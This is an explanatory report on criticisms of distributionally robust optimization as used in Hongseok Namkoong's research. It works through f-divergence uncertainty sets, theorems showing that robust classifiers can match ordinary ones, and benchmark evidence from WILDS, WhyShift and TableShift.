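# Criticisms of distributionally robust optimization in Hongseok Namkoong's work

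## What is distributionally robust optimization, and what has Namkoong used it for?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way to fit a statistical model, or make another decision from data, so that it performs as well as possible under the worst of many plausible probability distributions. Ordinary methods optimize for a single distribution, the one that produced the data. DRO developed in operations research and financial risk theory, and machine-learning researchers later adopted it in the hope of training models that keep working when conditions change.

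Hongseok Namkoong helped build the statistical theory behind that hope, beginning at Stanford, where he completed his doctorate in 2019 under John Duchi and Peter Glynn. He then spent a year at Facebook and joined Columbia Business School as an assistant professor in 2020, according to his curriculum vitae (Namkoong, 2025).

### From average loss to worst-case loss

Most machine learning starts from ordinary training, which the field calls empirical risk minimization (ERM). A loss function ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on one example z. Ordinary training picks the θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

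minimize over θ: (1/n) × [ℓ(θ; z₁) + … + ℓ(θ; zₙ)]

A model can do much worse on some kinds of data than it does on average. Namkoong's (2018) lecture slides, *Distributional Robustness in Statistical Learning*, include an image classifier that averages 60 to 70% accuracy over 100 classes but has low accuracy on some of them, even though every class had the same number of training examples.

An average can also become outdated because of a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model learned from (the source) and the data it is used on (the target). In an X shift, also called covariate shift, some of the model's inputs (X) become more common and others rarer, as when a hospital starts to see older patients. In a Y|X shift, the relation between the inputs and the outcome the model predicts (Y) changes, so that patients with the same test results now fare differently,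 perhaps because the treatment is new. A Y|X shift makes the source data wrong about how patients fare, while a pure X shift leaves them accurate for each kind of patient, though they may include too few patients of some kinds.

DRO replaces the average with a worst case:

minimize over θ: the largest average loss that any distribution Q in the set U gives to θ

The uncertainty set U is the collection of distributions on which the model should perform well. DRO is usually described as a game in which the learner picks a model and an adversary then picks the distribution in U on which that model does worst. If U contains only the training distribution, DRO is ordinary training. If U contains every distribution over the training examples, the adversary puts all the probability on the worst example. A useful U lies between these extremes.

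### The adversary as a reweighter

Most of Namkoong's sets are f-divergence balls, which contain every distribution Q whose f-divergence from the training distribution P is at most a chosen radius. The f-divergence is the average of f(r(z)) under P, where r(z) is the ratio of Q's density to P's at the point z, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If r(z) = 2, z turns up twice as often under Q as under P. Taking f(r) = r log r gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and f(r) = (r − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence.

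Under this definition, Q cannot give any probability to something that P rules out, so with a finite sample the adversary can only change how much existing data points count, not add new ones. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) write the problem in this form in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, whose theorems on classification are a central criticism of the method. The adversary chooses one weight r for each training example. The weights must be non-negative and average 1, and the average of f(r) must stay within the radius.

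Take four training examples with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. Measure distance by the average of (r − 1)² and set the radius at 0.5. The worst weights are these:

| | Loss | Worst weight r | (r − 1)² | r × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Example 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Example 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Example 4 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.44 | 2.20 |
| Average | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

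The ordinary average loss is 0.40 and the worst-case loss is 0.65. Duchi and Namkoong (2016) derive a short formula for the worst-case loss in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*. The adversary raises the loss above the mean by the average of (r − 1) × (loss − mean). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this increase is at most √(radius × variance), and it reaches that limit when r − 1 is proportional to loss − mean. The variance of the four losses is 0.125, so the worst-case loss is 0.40 + √(0.5 × 0.125) = 0.65.

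The formula is exact as long as no weight has to go below zero, which here means up to a radius of about 1.39. Past that radius, the easiest example gets zero weight, and by radius 3 the adversary can put all the weight on the fourth example, giving a loss of 1.0.

Radii from different papers can't always be compared directly, because the scales differ. Duchi and Namkoong multiply the chi-square divergence by ½, so a radius of 0.5 in this report is 0.25 in their papers.

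Reweighting of this kind mixes the two sorts of shift, changing both how common an input is and how often each outcome follows it. Suppose that examples 3 and 4 are patients with identical test results, and only the first recovered. In the training data, such patients are half of all cases, and half of them recover. Under the worst weights, they are three quarters of all cases, and only about 27% of them recover. Namkoong later worked on sets that allow only X shift, but the balls in this section allow both.

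### A radius that shrinks as the data grow

Namkoong has put this machinery to two quite different uses, and a criticism that hits one may miss the other.

The first use assumes that the target distribution is the same as the source and guards against an unrepresentative sample. The ball's radius is ρ/n for some constant ρ, so the ball shrinks toward the training distribution as the number of examples n grows. Namkoong and Duchi (2016), in *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences*, developed algorithms for this version, aiming for calibrated confidence intervals and a good trade-off between bias and variance. According to the slides, the method is a game in which an adversary reweights the examples while the learner runs stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, and it is about as fast as stochastic gradient descent alone.

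The variance paper, whose conference version came out in 2017, explains what the shrinking ball achieves. Under a standard bound, a model's true average loss is, with high probability, at most its training loss plus a multiple of √(variance/n) and a smaller term. Of two models with the same training loss, the one whose losses vary less therefore has the better guarantee. Minimizing the mean plus that variance term directly is in general a non-convex problem. Even for a loss as simple as |θ − X|, the standard deviation as a function of θ can have several local minima. By the formula above, the robust objective is approximately the mean plus √(2ρ × variance/n) in the paper's scaling. It is convex whenever the loss is, which makes this form of variance penalty practical to minimize.

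The penalty soon becomes small as n grows. With ρ = 1, the worst case in the four-loss example (n = 4) exceeds the mean by 0.25. If the sample instead contains 10,000 losses, with the same four values in equal numbers, the excess falls to 0.005.

In this use, a modeller can set the radius ρ to match a desired confidence level, such as 99%. Duchi and Namkoong show that, for bounded losses, the true loss of the chosen model exceeds its worst-case training loss by at most a constant times ρ/n, except with a probability that falls exponentially in ρ. The choice of f hardly matters, since every smooth f leads to the same variance penalty in the limit. The complaint that the uncertainty set is arbitrary is therefore weak here.

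The gains are modest, though. In one constructed problem, the excess loss falls at a rate of (log n)/n, compared with 1/√n for ordinary training. In classification experiments, the method did better on rare classes and slightly worse on common ones. When the statistical model is correctly specified, ordinary training is already efficient and the robust version adds some bias. Nobody should expect a ball that shrinks to nothing to protect against a real shift. Hu and colleagues distinguish their fixed radius from the shrinking one in Namkoong and Duchi's papers in a footnote.

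### A radius that stays fixed

Holding the radius constant as n grows changes the aim. In the repeated four-loss sample, the worst-case loss stays at 0.65 whether n is 4 or 10,000. The adversary now represents a problem that more data from the same source will not fix, such as a new environment or a subgroup that has little weight in the average.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) addresses the subgroup problem. Its motivating example is a speech recognizer that works badly for people with minority accents. Those speakers stop using it, so the next round of training data contains fewer of them, and the recognizer gets worse for those who remain. In a simulation with two groups of equal size and similar initial accuracy, ordinary training drifted towards one group by chance, and after 500 rounds the other had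 almost vanished from the data.

A developer who knew which group each person belonged to could easily track the worst-off group's loss, but often nobody has recorded group membership. The paper gives a bound that needs no labels: the average loss of a minority group with share α of the data is at most the worst-case loss over a chi-square ball of radius (1/α − 1)². The bound holds because a group is a reweighting of the whole population, with more weight on its members and less on everyone else, and a large enough ball must contain that reweighting. The developer only has to guess how small the smallest group might be.

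That radius is larger than necessary, which makes the objective more pessimistic. By the same measure of distance, a radius of 1/α − 1 is enough to put all the weight on a group that makes up a share α of the data. For a group that makes up a fifth of the data, this is 4, while the paper's formula gives 16.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested DRO on text autocomplete. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard-American English, in varying proportions, and asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to use the system to type tweets in one dialect or the other. DRO raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the share who would keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight loss for the majority. These are real human judgements, which is unusual in this literature. The long-run results are less direct,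 because the researchers used the survey answers to simulate how the user base would evolve. They also assigned each worker a dialect through the tweets they gave them to type.

Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that outliers can be indistinguishable from a neglected minority, because the adversary selects examples only by their high loss. They add that the bound can be loose, notably for the 0-1 loss (1 for a wrong classification, 0 for a right one), and advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions.

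*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018; published in a journal in 2021) gives the general theory of the fixed radius. If the target distribution lies inside the ball, the model's average loss there is no higher than its worst-case loss over the ball, and the ideal DRO solution is the model with the lowest worst-case loss. But ordinary training may well do better on the particular shift that happens, and Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that their formulation does not, on its face, guarantee any improvement for shifts other than the worst one.

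They also show that guarding against shifts in the ball amounts to controlling the tail of the losses. The worst-case objective penalizes only the amount by which a loss exceeds a certain threshold. In a limiting case of the family, the objective is the average loss of the worst subpopulation with at least a share α of the data, known in finance as conditional value-at-risk. In the four-loss example, the worst half averages 0.65, which matches the earlier worst case only by coincidence, and the worst quarter averages 1.0. In stylized examples where several hidden groups each follow their own linear relation, shrinking α moves the solution from the ordinary fit to the best fit for the worst-off group, again without group labels.

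But in some problems, robustness changes nothing. For example, if a linear regression model is correct and its noise is symmetric with a single peak, the model that minimizes the average squared loss also minimizes the worst-case loss for every f-divergence.

Protection against distribution shift requires more data, and how much more depends on how fast f grows. Suppose f(r) grows like r^k. When k is small, extreme weights add little to the divergence, so the ball is larger. For bounded losses, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the gap between the fitted model's worst-case loss and the best achievable one shrinks like n^(−1/max(k*, 2)), where k* = k/(k − 1), up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate across all distributions. The chi-square divergence has k = 2, so k* = 2 and the rate is 1/√n. With k = 1.5 the rate drops to n^(−1/3), and halving the gap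 takes eight times as much data instead of four. The rate is slower because the worst-case loss can depend on rare, high-loss events, and estimating it requires seeing some of them. These rates are for the hardest data distributions. For a fixed distribution, under smoothness conditions, the fitted parameters still converge at 1/√n.

The paper's experiments mostly agree with the theory. In one, models were trained on handwritten digits with a small share of typed ones mixed in, then tested on typed digits. With ten typed images per digit in training, DRO cut the error on typed nines from 19.0% to 10.8%, while accuracy on handwritten digits fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. With no typed images in training, DRO reduced the overall error on typed digits only from 17.4% to 16.8%, and it did worse on typed sixes. This is about what one would expect, since DRO can only reweight the training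 examples and there were no typed digits to emphasize.

On photographs of 120 dog breeds, DRO raised the share of images with the right breed among the model's top five guesses from 3% to 17% for the hardest breed and from 28% to 38% overall. Robustness should not improve the average, so Duchi and Namkoong suspect that DRO was acting partly as a regularizer, which reduces overfitting. The experiment cannot separate the effect of regularization from that of robustness.

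When the radius is fixed, the choice of ball matters even in large samples. Duchi and Namkoong say "the most important limitation" of their work concerns guidance on that choice, and they doubt that a user could justify one f over another. They offer two rules of thumb. One is to split the training data into five groups by the value of the outcome, hold out part of each, and keep the settings that do best on the worst group. The other is to tune on a small extra dataset from a harder-than-average population. Both did reasonably well in simulations, but neither has a guarantee for shifts outside the chosen ball.

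Namkoong has also worked with a different kind of set, the Wasserstein ball. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017), the adversary moves data points, subject to a penalty, instead of reweighting them, so it can reach inputs that are not in the sample.

Critics of DRO make four main complaints: that in classification it can be equivalent to ordinary training, that it is too pessimistic, that its results depend on an arbitrary choice of uncertainty set, and that it yields little improvement on real data.

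## Can a robust classifier be no different from an ordinary one, and is the worst case too pessimistic?

Hu and colleagues make the strongest theoretical objection to DRO. They study f-divergence balls of fixed radius, the version of DRO meant to guard against real shifts, and show that in classification it tends to produce the classifier that best fits the training distribution. The result depends on people judging classifiers by the 0-1 loss, which counts mistakes, but training them on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that an algorithm can minimize. A common surrogate is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right class.

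### Ranking classifiers by their worst case

Under the 0-1 loss every mistake costs exactly 1, so the adversary has no reason to prefer one mistake to another. It does best by giving all mistakes the same high weight and all correct answers the same low one. The worst-case error then depends only on the ordinary error rate p. For a chi-square ball of radius 0.5, the variance formula gives:

worst-case error = p + √(0.5 × p × (1 − p))

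A classifier with 10% error has a worst-case error of 31.2%, and one with 20% error has a worst-case error of 48.3%. The formula increases with p, so the classifier with the lower error on the training distribution also has the lower worst-case error. Once p reaches two thirds, the adversary can put all its weight on mistakes, so every classifier with at least that much error has a worst-case error of 100%. Hu and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that classifiers rank the same way by ordinary and worst-case error for f-divergence balls in general, on a finite sample as well as on the full distribution, as long as the worst-case error is below 100%.

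When the objective is the average loss of the worst subpopulation with share α, the worst-case error is p/α, capped at 100%.

A developer who picks a model or tunes its regularization by worst-case error will therefore make the same choices as one who uses ordinary error. This is the firmest of the results because it requires no assumptions about the model or the amount of data. It applies fully to Namkoong's fixed-radius balls whenever someone uses them to score classifiers.

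### Training on a surrogate loss

Cross-entropy penalizes a confident mistake more than a narrow one, so Theorem 1 does not establish what happens in training. Theorem 2 covers the ideal case, in which the learner knows the true distribution and can choose any function. With a standard surrogate loss, ordinary training then gives the Bayes optimal classifier, which predicts the most probable class for each input. DRO gives the same predictions, at least on inputs to which the adversary gives some weight.

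The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that most patients with certain test results recover, but the DRO model predicts that they won't. This prediction would be optimal only if the adversary had given the patients who don't recover enough weight to make them the majority. But the model's losses are higher on the patients who do recover, so the adversary could increase the loss by moving weight back to them, which contradicts the assumption that this was a solution.

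DRO can still change how confident the model is. Suppose all patients have the same test results and 30% relapse. Ordinary training with cross-entropy gives a relapse probability of 30%. At radius 0.1, the adversary can raise the relapse rate to 44.5%, and the DRO model gives 44.5%. At radius 0.5, the adversary can raise the rate to 62%, but the DRO model gives 50%, and no larger radius pushes it higher. At 50%, both outcomes have the same loss, so reweighting the patients can't raise the average loss.

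Hu and colleagues found something similar in 12 comparisons on standard datasets, using a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.5. As expected, DRO always had the lowest worst-case surrogate loss. In six of the comparisons that loss was 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the loss from giving each of two classes a probability of 50%. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000, the DRO model made about as many mistakes as the ordinary one but was far less confident. Its error rate was 15.4%, compared with 15.3% for ordinary training, and its average surrogate loss was 0.65, compared with 0.33.

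Theorem 3 covers finite data and limited models, linear or neural, that output a single number, as in binary classification. The adversary's weight on an example depends only on its loss and never falls as the loss rises, so the weights can be built into the loss function. Multiplying the surrogate's slope at each point by the adversary's weight for that level of loss gives a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily, as the exponential loss does compared with the logistic loss. Every stationary point of DRO (parameter values where training can stop) is also a stationary point of ordinary training on the steeper loss. Under mild conditions the steeper loss is itself a standard surrogate, so minimizing it also targets the best classifier for the training distribution.

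### How far the theorems reach

Theorem 3 does not show that DRO is the same as ordinary training. The steeper loss depends on the DRO solution, so it isn't known until the DRO problem has been solved. And when the model class is limited, different surrogate losses can give different classifiers. For example, when no straight line separates the classes, the loss determines which errors a linear classifier makes.

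The experiments show such differences, mostly to DRO's disadvantage. On a letter-recognition task, the error rate was 17.5% with ordinary training and 28.0% with DRO. DRO's ordinary error was higher in all 12 comparisons, though often only slightly. In Namkoong's experiment with typed digits, however, DRO did much better on the rare, difficult nines. The theorems remove a general reason to expect DRO to produce robust classifiers, but the steeper loss could still help in some cases.

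They also concern only f-divergence balls. In a Wasserstein ball the adversary moves data points, so two classifiers with the same error rate can have different worst cases, depending on how close their correctly classified points lie to the decision boundary.

The algebra of Theorems 1 and 3 holds at any positive radius, so it also applies to Namkoong and Duchi's shrinking balls. This doesn't undermine their method, because the method is meant to achieve low error on the training distribution.

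The conclusion also does not apply to regression, but for a different reason. A developer who trains on squared error usually judges the model by squared error too, so a steeper loss can make the model more robust by that measure. It also makes the model sensitive to outliers, because a mistyped outcome produces a huge loss and the adversary gives it a huge weight.

Classification has this problem too. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained a small neural network on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will commit another crime. DRO was less accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy fluctuated from one pass over the data to the next. It became stable and accurate after they removed the 1,000 highest-loss examples of the 5,049 in the training set, and got worse again when they flipped 20% of the remaining labels. They propose dropping a small fraction of the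 highest-loss examples in each batch before applying DRO. But as Hashimoto and colleagues had warned, some of the 1,000 may have been examples from a neglected minority rather than outliers.

### An adversary with too much freedom

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to an adversary that can set the weight of every example separately. It gives more weight to examples with higher losses, and the resulting distribution need not resemble one that could occur in practice. They propose a form of Group DRO in which users sort the training data into groups and the adversary can change only the proportions of the groups. The groups could be classes, subcategories of a class, or the times and places of data collection.

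For a chi-square ball of moderate radius, the worst-case error equals the ordinary error plus √(radius × variance of the error rate between groups). This penalizes a classifier that does well on some groups and badly on others. The table compares two classifiers at radius 0.5.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the majority (90% of the data) | 5% | 12% |
| Error on the minority (10% of the data) | 55% | 12% |
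| Ordinary error | 10% | 12% |
| Worst case, reweighting any example | 31.2% | 35.0% |
| Worst case, reweighting whole groups | 20.6% | 12% |

Unrestricted DRO ranks model A above model B, even though A is less accurate than a coin toss on the minority. It counts a mistake the same in either group, so it does not account for the concentration of A's mistakes in one group. The group adversary can raise the minority's share from 10% to 31.2%, which raises A's error rate but leaves B's unchanged.

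On the Adult dataset, with the two income classes as groups and a Kullback-Leibler ball, the worst-case group-reweighted error was 30.4% for ordinary training, 30.4% for unrestricted DRO and 19.1% for the group version. With a chi-square ball, the figures were 24.9%, 24.8% and 19.1%. But the group version had a higher ordinary error, 18.7% instead of 15.3%.

Hu and colleagues expected this gain, since they tested the group version on the same kind of shift it was trained for. The gain did not appear on satellite-image data with classes as groups. There, the group version had a worst case of 39.6%, against 39.5% for ordinary training, and its ordinary error was higher, at 32.2% against 25.2%.

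The remedy also needs group labels, which Hashimoto and colleagues had set out to do without, and it does not protect against changes inside a group. The difficult part of the criticism for Namkoong's fairness work is that, without labels or some other structure, the worst-case error rate does not show which people the mistakes affect.

### The wider charge of pessimism

When Hu and colleagues call DRO too pessimistic, they mean that the adversary is so strong that the learner can do no better than fit the training distribution. The more common complaint is that DRO gives up performance to protect against distributions that will rarely occur. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, point out that for many popular uncertainty sets, the worst-case distribution puts all its probability on only a few points. In a classic example, a seller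 must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand, and the worst-case demand takes just two values. They also note that the field has no agreed definition of conservatism.

They propose minimizing a blend, (1 − θ) × the average loss + θ × the worst-case loss, with θ between 0 and 1. This adds little for Namkoong's chi-square balls. By the variance formula, the blend is the same as DRO with the radius multiplied by θ², as long as no weight has to go below zero. For example, an equal blend (θ = 0.5) at radius 0.5 is the same as DRO at radius 0.125.

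The complaint that the worst case puts its weight on a few points is also weaker for these balls at moderate radii, because every training example keeps some weight. The remaining criticism, which Namkoong has accepted, is that the adversary can choose weights that match no plausible change in the world.

### Letting only the inputs shift

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, call unrestricted DRO "frequently too conservative". Their alternative lets only the distribution of inputs shift. It considers the worst case over subpopulations of inputs that make up at least a chosen share of the data, while keeping the distribution of outcomes given inputs the same as in training. The worst case then depends on the average loss at each input, so examples no longer get extra weight just because their individual outcomes happened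 to produce high losses.

The earlier four-loss example shows the effect. Examples 3 and 4 were patients with identical test results, so an adversary restricted to X shift has to give them equal weight, and only their average loss of 0.65 matters. At radius 0.5, the restriction lowers the worst-case loss from 0.65 to 0.58. The adversary can still raise these patients' share of all cases from half to 85%, but half of them still recover.

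A simulated regression in the paper shows how this can change the fitted model. In the data, 85% of the examples have positive inputs and very noisy outcomes, and the other 15% have negative inputs and no noise. The model is a line through the origin, and the slope that fits the majority is wrong for the minority. Ordinary training neglects the minority. Unrestricted DRO mostly does too, because the largest individual losses come from noise in the majority. The X-only version gives the minority more weight because the minority's average loss is high.

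The average loss at each input is hard to estimate. If several people have labelled the same item, one can average over their labels, but most inputs, such as a particular patient's record, occur only once. Duchi and colleagues therefore assume that the average loss changes smoothly with the input, and use neighbouring examples in place of repeated observations.

This makes the guarantee much weaker. With d input variables, the error in their bound shrinks at best like n^(−1/(d+1)). With ten variables, halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data, compared with four times at the usual 1/√n rate. They consider the bound too pessimistic, and in simulations with 50 variables their method beat both alternatives on the hardest 5% of cases once it had more than 1,000 examples. The user must also choose a smoothness constant. The method reduces to ordinary training when the constant is zero and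 approaches unrestricted DRO as the constant grows without limit. The optimization adds a variable for every pair of examples, or a million variables for 1,000 examples.

Duchi and colleagues briefly address Hu and colleagues' criticism. They acknowledge that unrestricted DRO with the 0-1 loss may produce a degenerate estimator that gives more weight to every misclassified example, and say that their version mitigates this by using the distances between inputs. This reply works when outcomes are noisy. If the majority and minority in the table above were two values of X, and the error rates came from noise in the labels, the X-only adversary would have to reweight each group as a whole. The method would then choose model B without needing group labels.

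The reply fails, at least in principle, when the input fully determines the outcome. Duchi and colleagues show that the X-only and unrestricted objectives are then the same, so Theorem 1 applies again. In many image-labelling tasks, the input comes close to determining the outcome. Any remaining advantage must come from the smoothing, which prevents the adversary from singling out one mistake among similar correct answers.

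Their experiments fit this account fairly well. On a regression task, predicting how similar people find pairs of words, unrestricted DRO cut the error on the hardest 5% of pairs by nearly half, and the X-only version cut it further. They also tested classification on COMPAS, where outcomes are very noisy. They split the data in seven ways and measured the error on the worse-off side of each split, which was 37.5% to 44.6% with ordinary training. Unrestricted DRO raised this error on every split, by 1 to 11 points depending on the split and the form of the objective. With its better smoothness setting, the X-only version lowered it by 1.1 to 2.6 points on six splits and raised it by 0.4 points on the seventh. Zhai and colleagues blamed outliers for DRO's failure on the same dataset, but the two explanations are similar, because many offenders with high losses may have been unpredictable.

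Assuming that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed can also be too optimistic. Duchi and colleagues note that a recidivism dataset may omit variables such as income or location, which can affect reoffending differently across groups. They extend the method to allow a limited effect of such hidden variables, but the user has to supply the limit.

### Using what is known about the target

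Sometimes a developer has inputs from the target population but no outcomes. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2024) uses such data to restrict the adversary, in a method called iso-DRL. The method compares inputs from the source and the target to estimate how much more common each kind of input is in the target. It relies only on the order of these estimates, because their values may be inaccurate. The adversary may choose any weights within the ball, as long as inputs with higher estimates never get lower weights.

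How much this helps depends on which inputs have high losses. The four losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 can be treated as averages for four kinds of input. If the estimate ranks the highest-loss inputs as the most under-represented, the constraint changes nothing and the worst case stays at 0.65. If the ranking is reversed, the adversary can do no better than equal weights, and the worst case falls to the ordinary average of 0.40.

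Gui and colleagues tested the method on prediction intervals for wine quality, using white wines as the source and red wines as the target. The intervals were meant to contain the true score 90% of the time. Uncorrected intervals did so less often, as did intervals that used the estimated weights without allowing for error in them. Ordinary DRO's intervals contained the score far more often than required, but they were extremely wide. The constrained version's intervals contained it about 90% of the time without much extra width. Both robust methods used an estimate of the actual distance between the two kinds of wine as the radius, so the excess width came largely from ordinary DRO guarding against every distribution within that radius.

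This is good evidence that unrestricted DRO can be needlessly pessimistic, and that modest information can correct it. But iso-DRL assumes pure X shift and evaluates models that are already trained. It would not help a developer who has no data from the target.

### Robustness as a trade-off

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem*, defend DRO without restricting the adversary. They argue that users need not believe in the worst case. For a small uncertainty set, the worst-case loss is approximately the average loss plus a multiple of the "worst-case sensitivity", which is how fast the expected loss rises as the distribution begins to move in the worst direction. For smooth f-divergences, this sensitivity is the standard deviation of the loss, which matches Duchi and Namkoong's variance formula.

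Solving the problem at a range of radii gives a curve of near-optimal trade-offs between average performance and sensitivity. A user can stop increasing the radius when further protection would worsen the average too much. On this view, a somewhat worse average doesn't mean the method has failed, because it comes with lower sensitivity. Gotoh and colleagues therefore object to choosing the radius by average performance on held-out data, since that ignores sensitivity.

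This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that DRO prepares for absurd scenarios, at least for small radii, where the approximation is good. The user still has to decide how much sensitivity is acceptable, and reducing sensitivity to one kind of error can increase it for another.

It does not exempt classification from Theorem 1. Under the 0-1 loss, the standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)), which rises with the error rate p up to 50%. Among classifiers that err less than half the time, the one with the fewest mistakes therefore also has the lowest sensitivity, so the trade-off curve between average error and sensitivity shrinks to a single point.

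## Does DRO beat ordinary training on real shifts, and does the choice of set matter?

Whether DRO helps in practice depends on which shifts occur and which models people train, and neither can be determined by theorems. Several research groups have compared DRO with ordinary training on data from different hospitals, states and years. The results are mostly unfavourable to DRO, and Namkoong co-wrote the most direct of these studies.

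### WILDS and Group DRO

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with shifts that arise in real use. Each example is labelled with its domain, such as the hospital or country it came from. Some of the datasets test a model on new domains. In one, the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from five hospitals, and the test images come from a hospital that is not in the training data.

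Other datasets test a model on groups it saw in training. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments in a set of 448,000 online comments. Each model has a true positive rate and a true negative rate on the comments that mention each of eight demographic identities. The score is the lowest of these rates, so a model that often flags harmless comments about Muslims scores poorly even if it does well on the rest.

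Models trained the ordinary way did substantially worse under the shift on all ten datasets. On satellite images, for example, accuracy was 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa. A gap remained with existing methods for handling shifts, including Group DRO, though some may have narrowed it on some datasets. Group DRO is most likely to help on CivilComments, because the test groups are the ones labelled in training. On the tumour data, giving more weight to the hardest training hospital may not help with a new one.

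WILDS is therefore a test of the wider DRO family. Group DRO is not Namkoong's f-divergence method, but the two share a known weakness. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* points out that a large network can reach zero loss on every training example, which minimizes both the average and the worst-case training loss. In that situation, Group DRO did no better than ordinary training, and both had low test accuracy on the worst group. An f-divergence ball has the same problem, because reweighting losses that are all zero changes nothing. DRO can make a difference only if something, such as strong regularization or early stopping, keeps the model from fitting every example.

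Zhai and colleagues tested DRO on large real datasets with shifts between subpopulations and found that it performed relatively poorly and was severely unstable. They attribute both problems partly to outliers, as in their COMPAS experiment.

### A test on census and traffic data

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), by Liu, Wang and colleagues including Namkoong, tested methods closer to his own. It introduced WhyShift, a benchmark of five tabular datasets (data in rows and columns) from the US census and traffic records. The researchers ran 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations. Five of the methods were forms of DRO: chi-square DRO and conditional value-at-risk, each in a standard and an outlier-resistant version, and Group DRO.

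The main comparison uses seven pairs of source and target. The table gives the accuracy lost by the best ordinary XGBoost model and the share of that loss due to X shift. The rest is due to Y|X shift. The last column compares DRO with the other methods.

| Prediction task and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to X shift | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 11% | Weak |
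| Recent change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 18% | Competitive |
| Long taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 0% | Competitive |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 38% | Weak |
| Severe accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 40% | Weak |
| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 87% | Weak |
| Income, younger to older (constructed) | 11.2 | 100% | Competitive |

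The type of shift does not explain where DRO did well. DRO was competitive on the taxi data, where the loss came entirely from Y|X shift, and on the constructed age shift, where it came entirely from X shift. A developer who knew only the type of shift could not have used these results to decide whether to use DRO.

The comparison also confounds the training objective with the type of model. All the DRO methods trained neural networks, while the methods for imbalanced data and for fairness used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Tree ensembles are often better on tabular data whatever the training objective, and here they were competitive in six of the seven settings. If DRO does worse than a tree-based method, the cause may therefore be the neural network. It is fairer to compare DRO with an ordinary neural network, which the study also included. DRO was also at a disadvantage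 in tuning because it has more hyperparameters than an ordinary network, but every method got the same 200 configurations per pair, so the search covered DRO's options less thoroughly.

The trees were not robust either, since they lost about as much accuracy between source and target as the other models did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the trees' advantage came from fitting the source better.

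### Tuning on the target

For the main results, the researchers chose each method's settings by its accuracy on held-out source data. For the shift from California to Puerto Rico, they also tried two criteria based on subgroups of the source data, but these made little difference. Choosing by accuracy on labelled target data improved DRO markedly.

This suggests that the candidates included useful DRO models, but source data was not enough to identify them. Testing only on source data favors models that do well on the distribution the user expects to leave. Scoring by worst-case error over an f-divergence ball would not help, because it ranks classifiers in the same order as ordinary error, as Hu and colleagues proved.

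The gain from target tuning is weak evidence for DRO, though. Tree ensembles also improved substantially with target tuning, so the gain is not specific to robust methods. And a worst-case method is meant to protect against a target the developer has not seen, whereas this tuning requires labelled target data, which the developer could also train on.

### How common are Y|X shifts?

Liu and colleagues report that most of the large accuracy losses in their data came from Y|X shift, but they give two figures for this. They say that 80% of 169 source-target pairs with losses above 8 percentage points suffered "primarily" from Y|X shift, without defining the word. They also say that Y|X shift accounted for more than half of the loss in 87.2% of the pairs, and for more than 60% of the loss in 70.2%.

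The number of pairs is also unclear. Elsewhere in the paper, 169 is the number of all possible pairs in the seven settings, including those with small losses. No whole number of pairs out of 169 gives 87.2%, since 147 would be 87.0% and 148 would be 87.6%. The percentages probably refer to a smaller set of pairs that passed the 8-point threshold. The conclusion that Y|X shift predominates in these data holds either way.

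The link between accuracy loss and Y|X shift may not hold for other tabular data. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 methods on 15 tasks, including hospital readmission, loan repayment and voting. They found no clear relation between the two. Accuracy loss instead correlated with changes in how common each outcome was, with a coefficient of 0.71.

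The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Either kind of shift can make an outcome more common, because the population may include more people who were always likely to have it, or similar people may now have it more often. The samples also differ. The best ordinary tree model lost more than 8 points on only four of the 15 tasks, and those four also had the largest changes in how often the outcome occurred.

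The findings on DRO itself are consistent across the studies. Gardner and colleagues found that no method consistently beat ordinary tree ensembles. Robust methods tended to narrow the gap between source and target performance by doing worse on the source rather than better on the target. Their DRO methods also used neural networks, so the comparison with tree ensembles has the same confound between training method and model type.

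### Does the uncertainty set drive the results?

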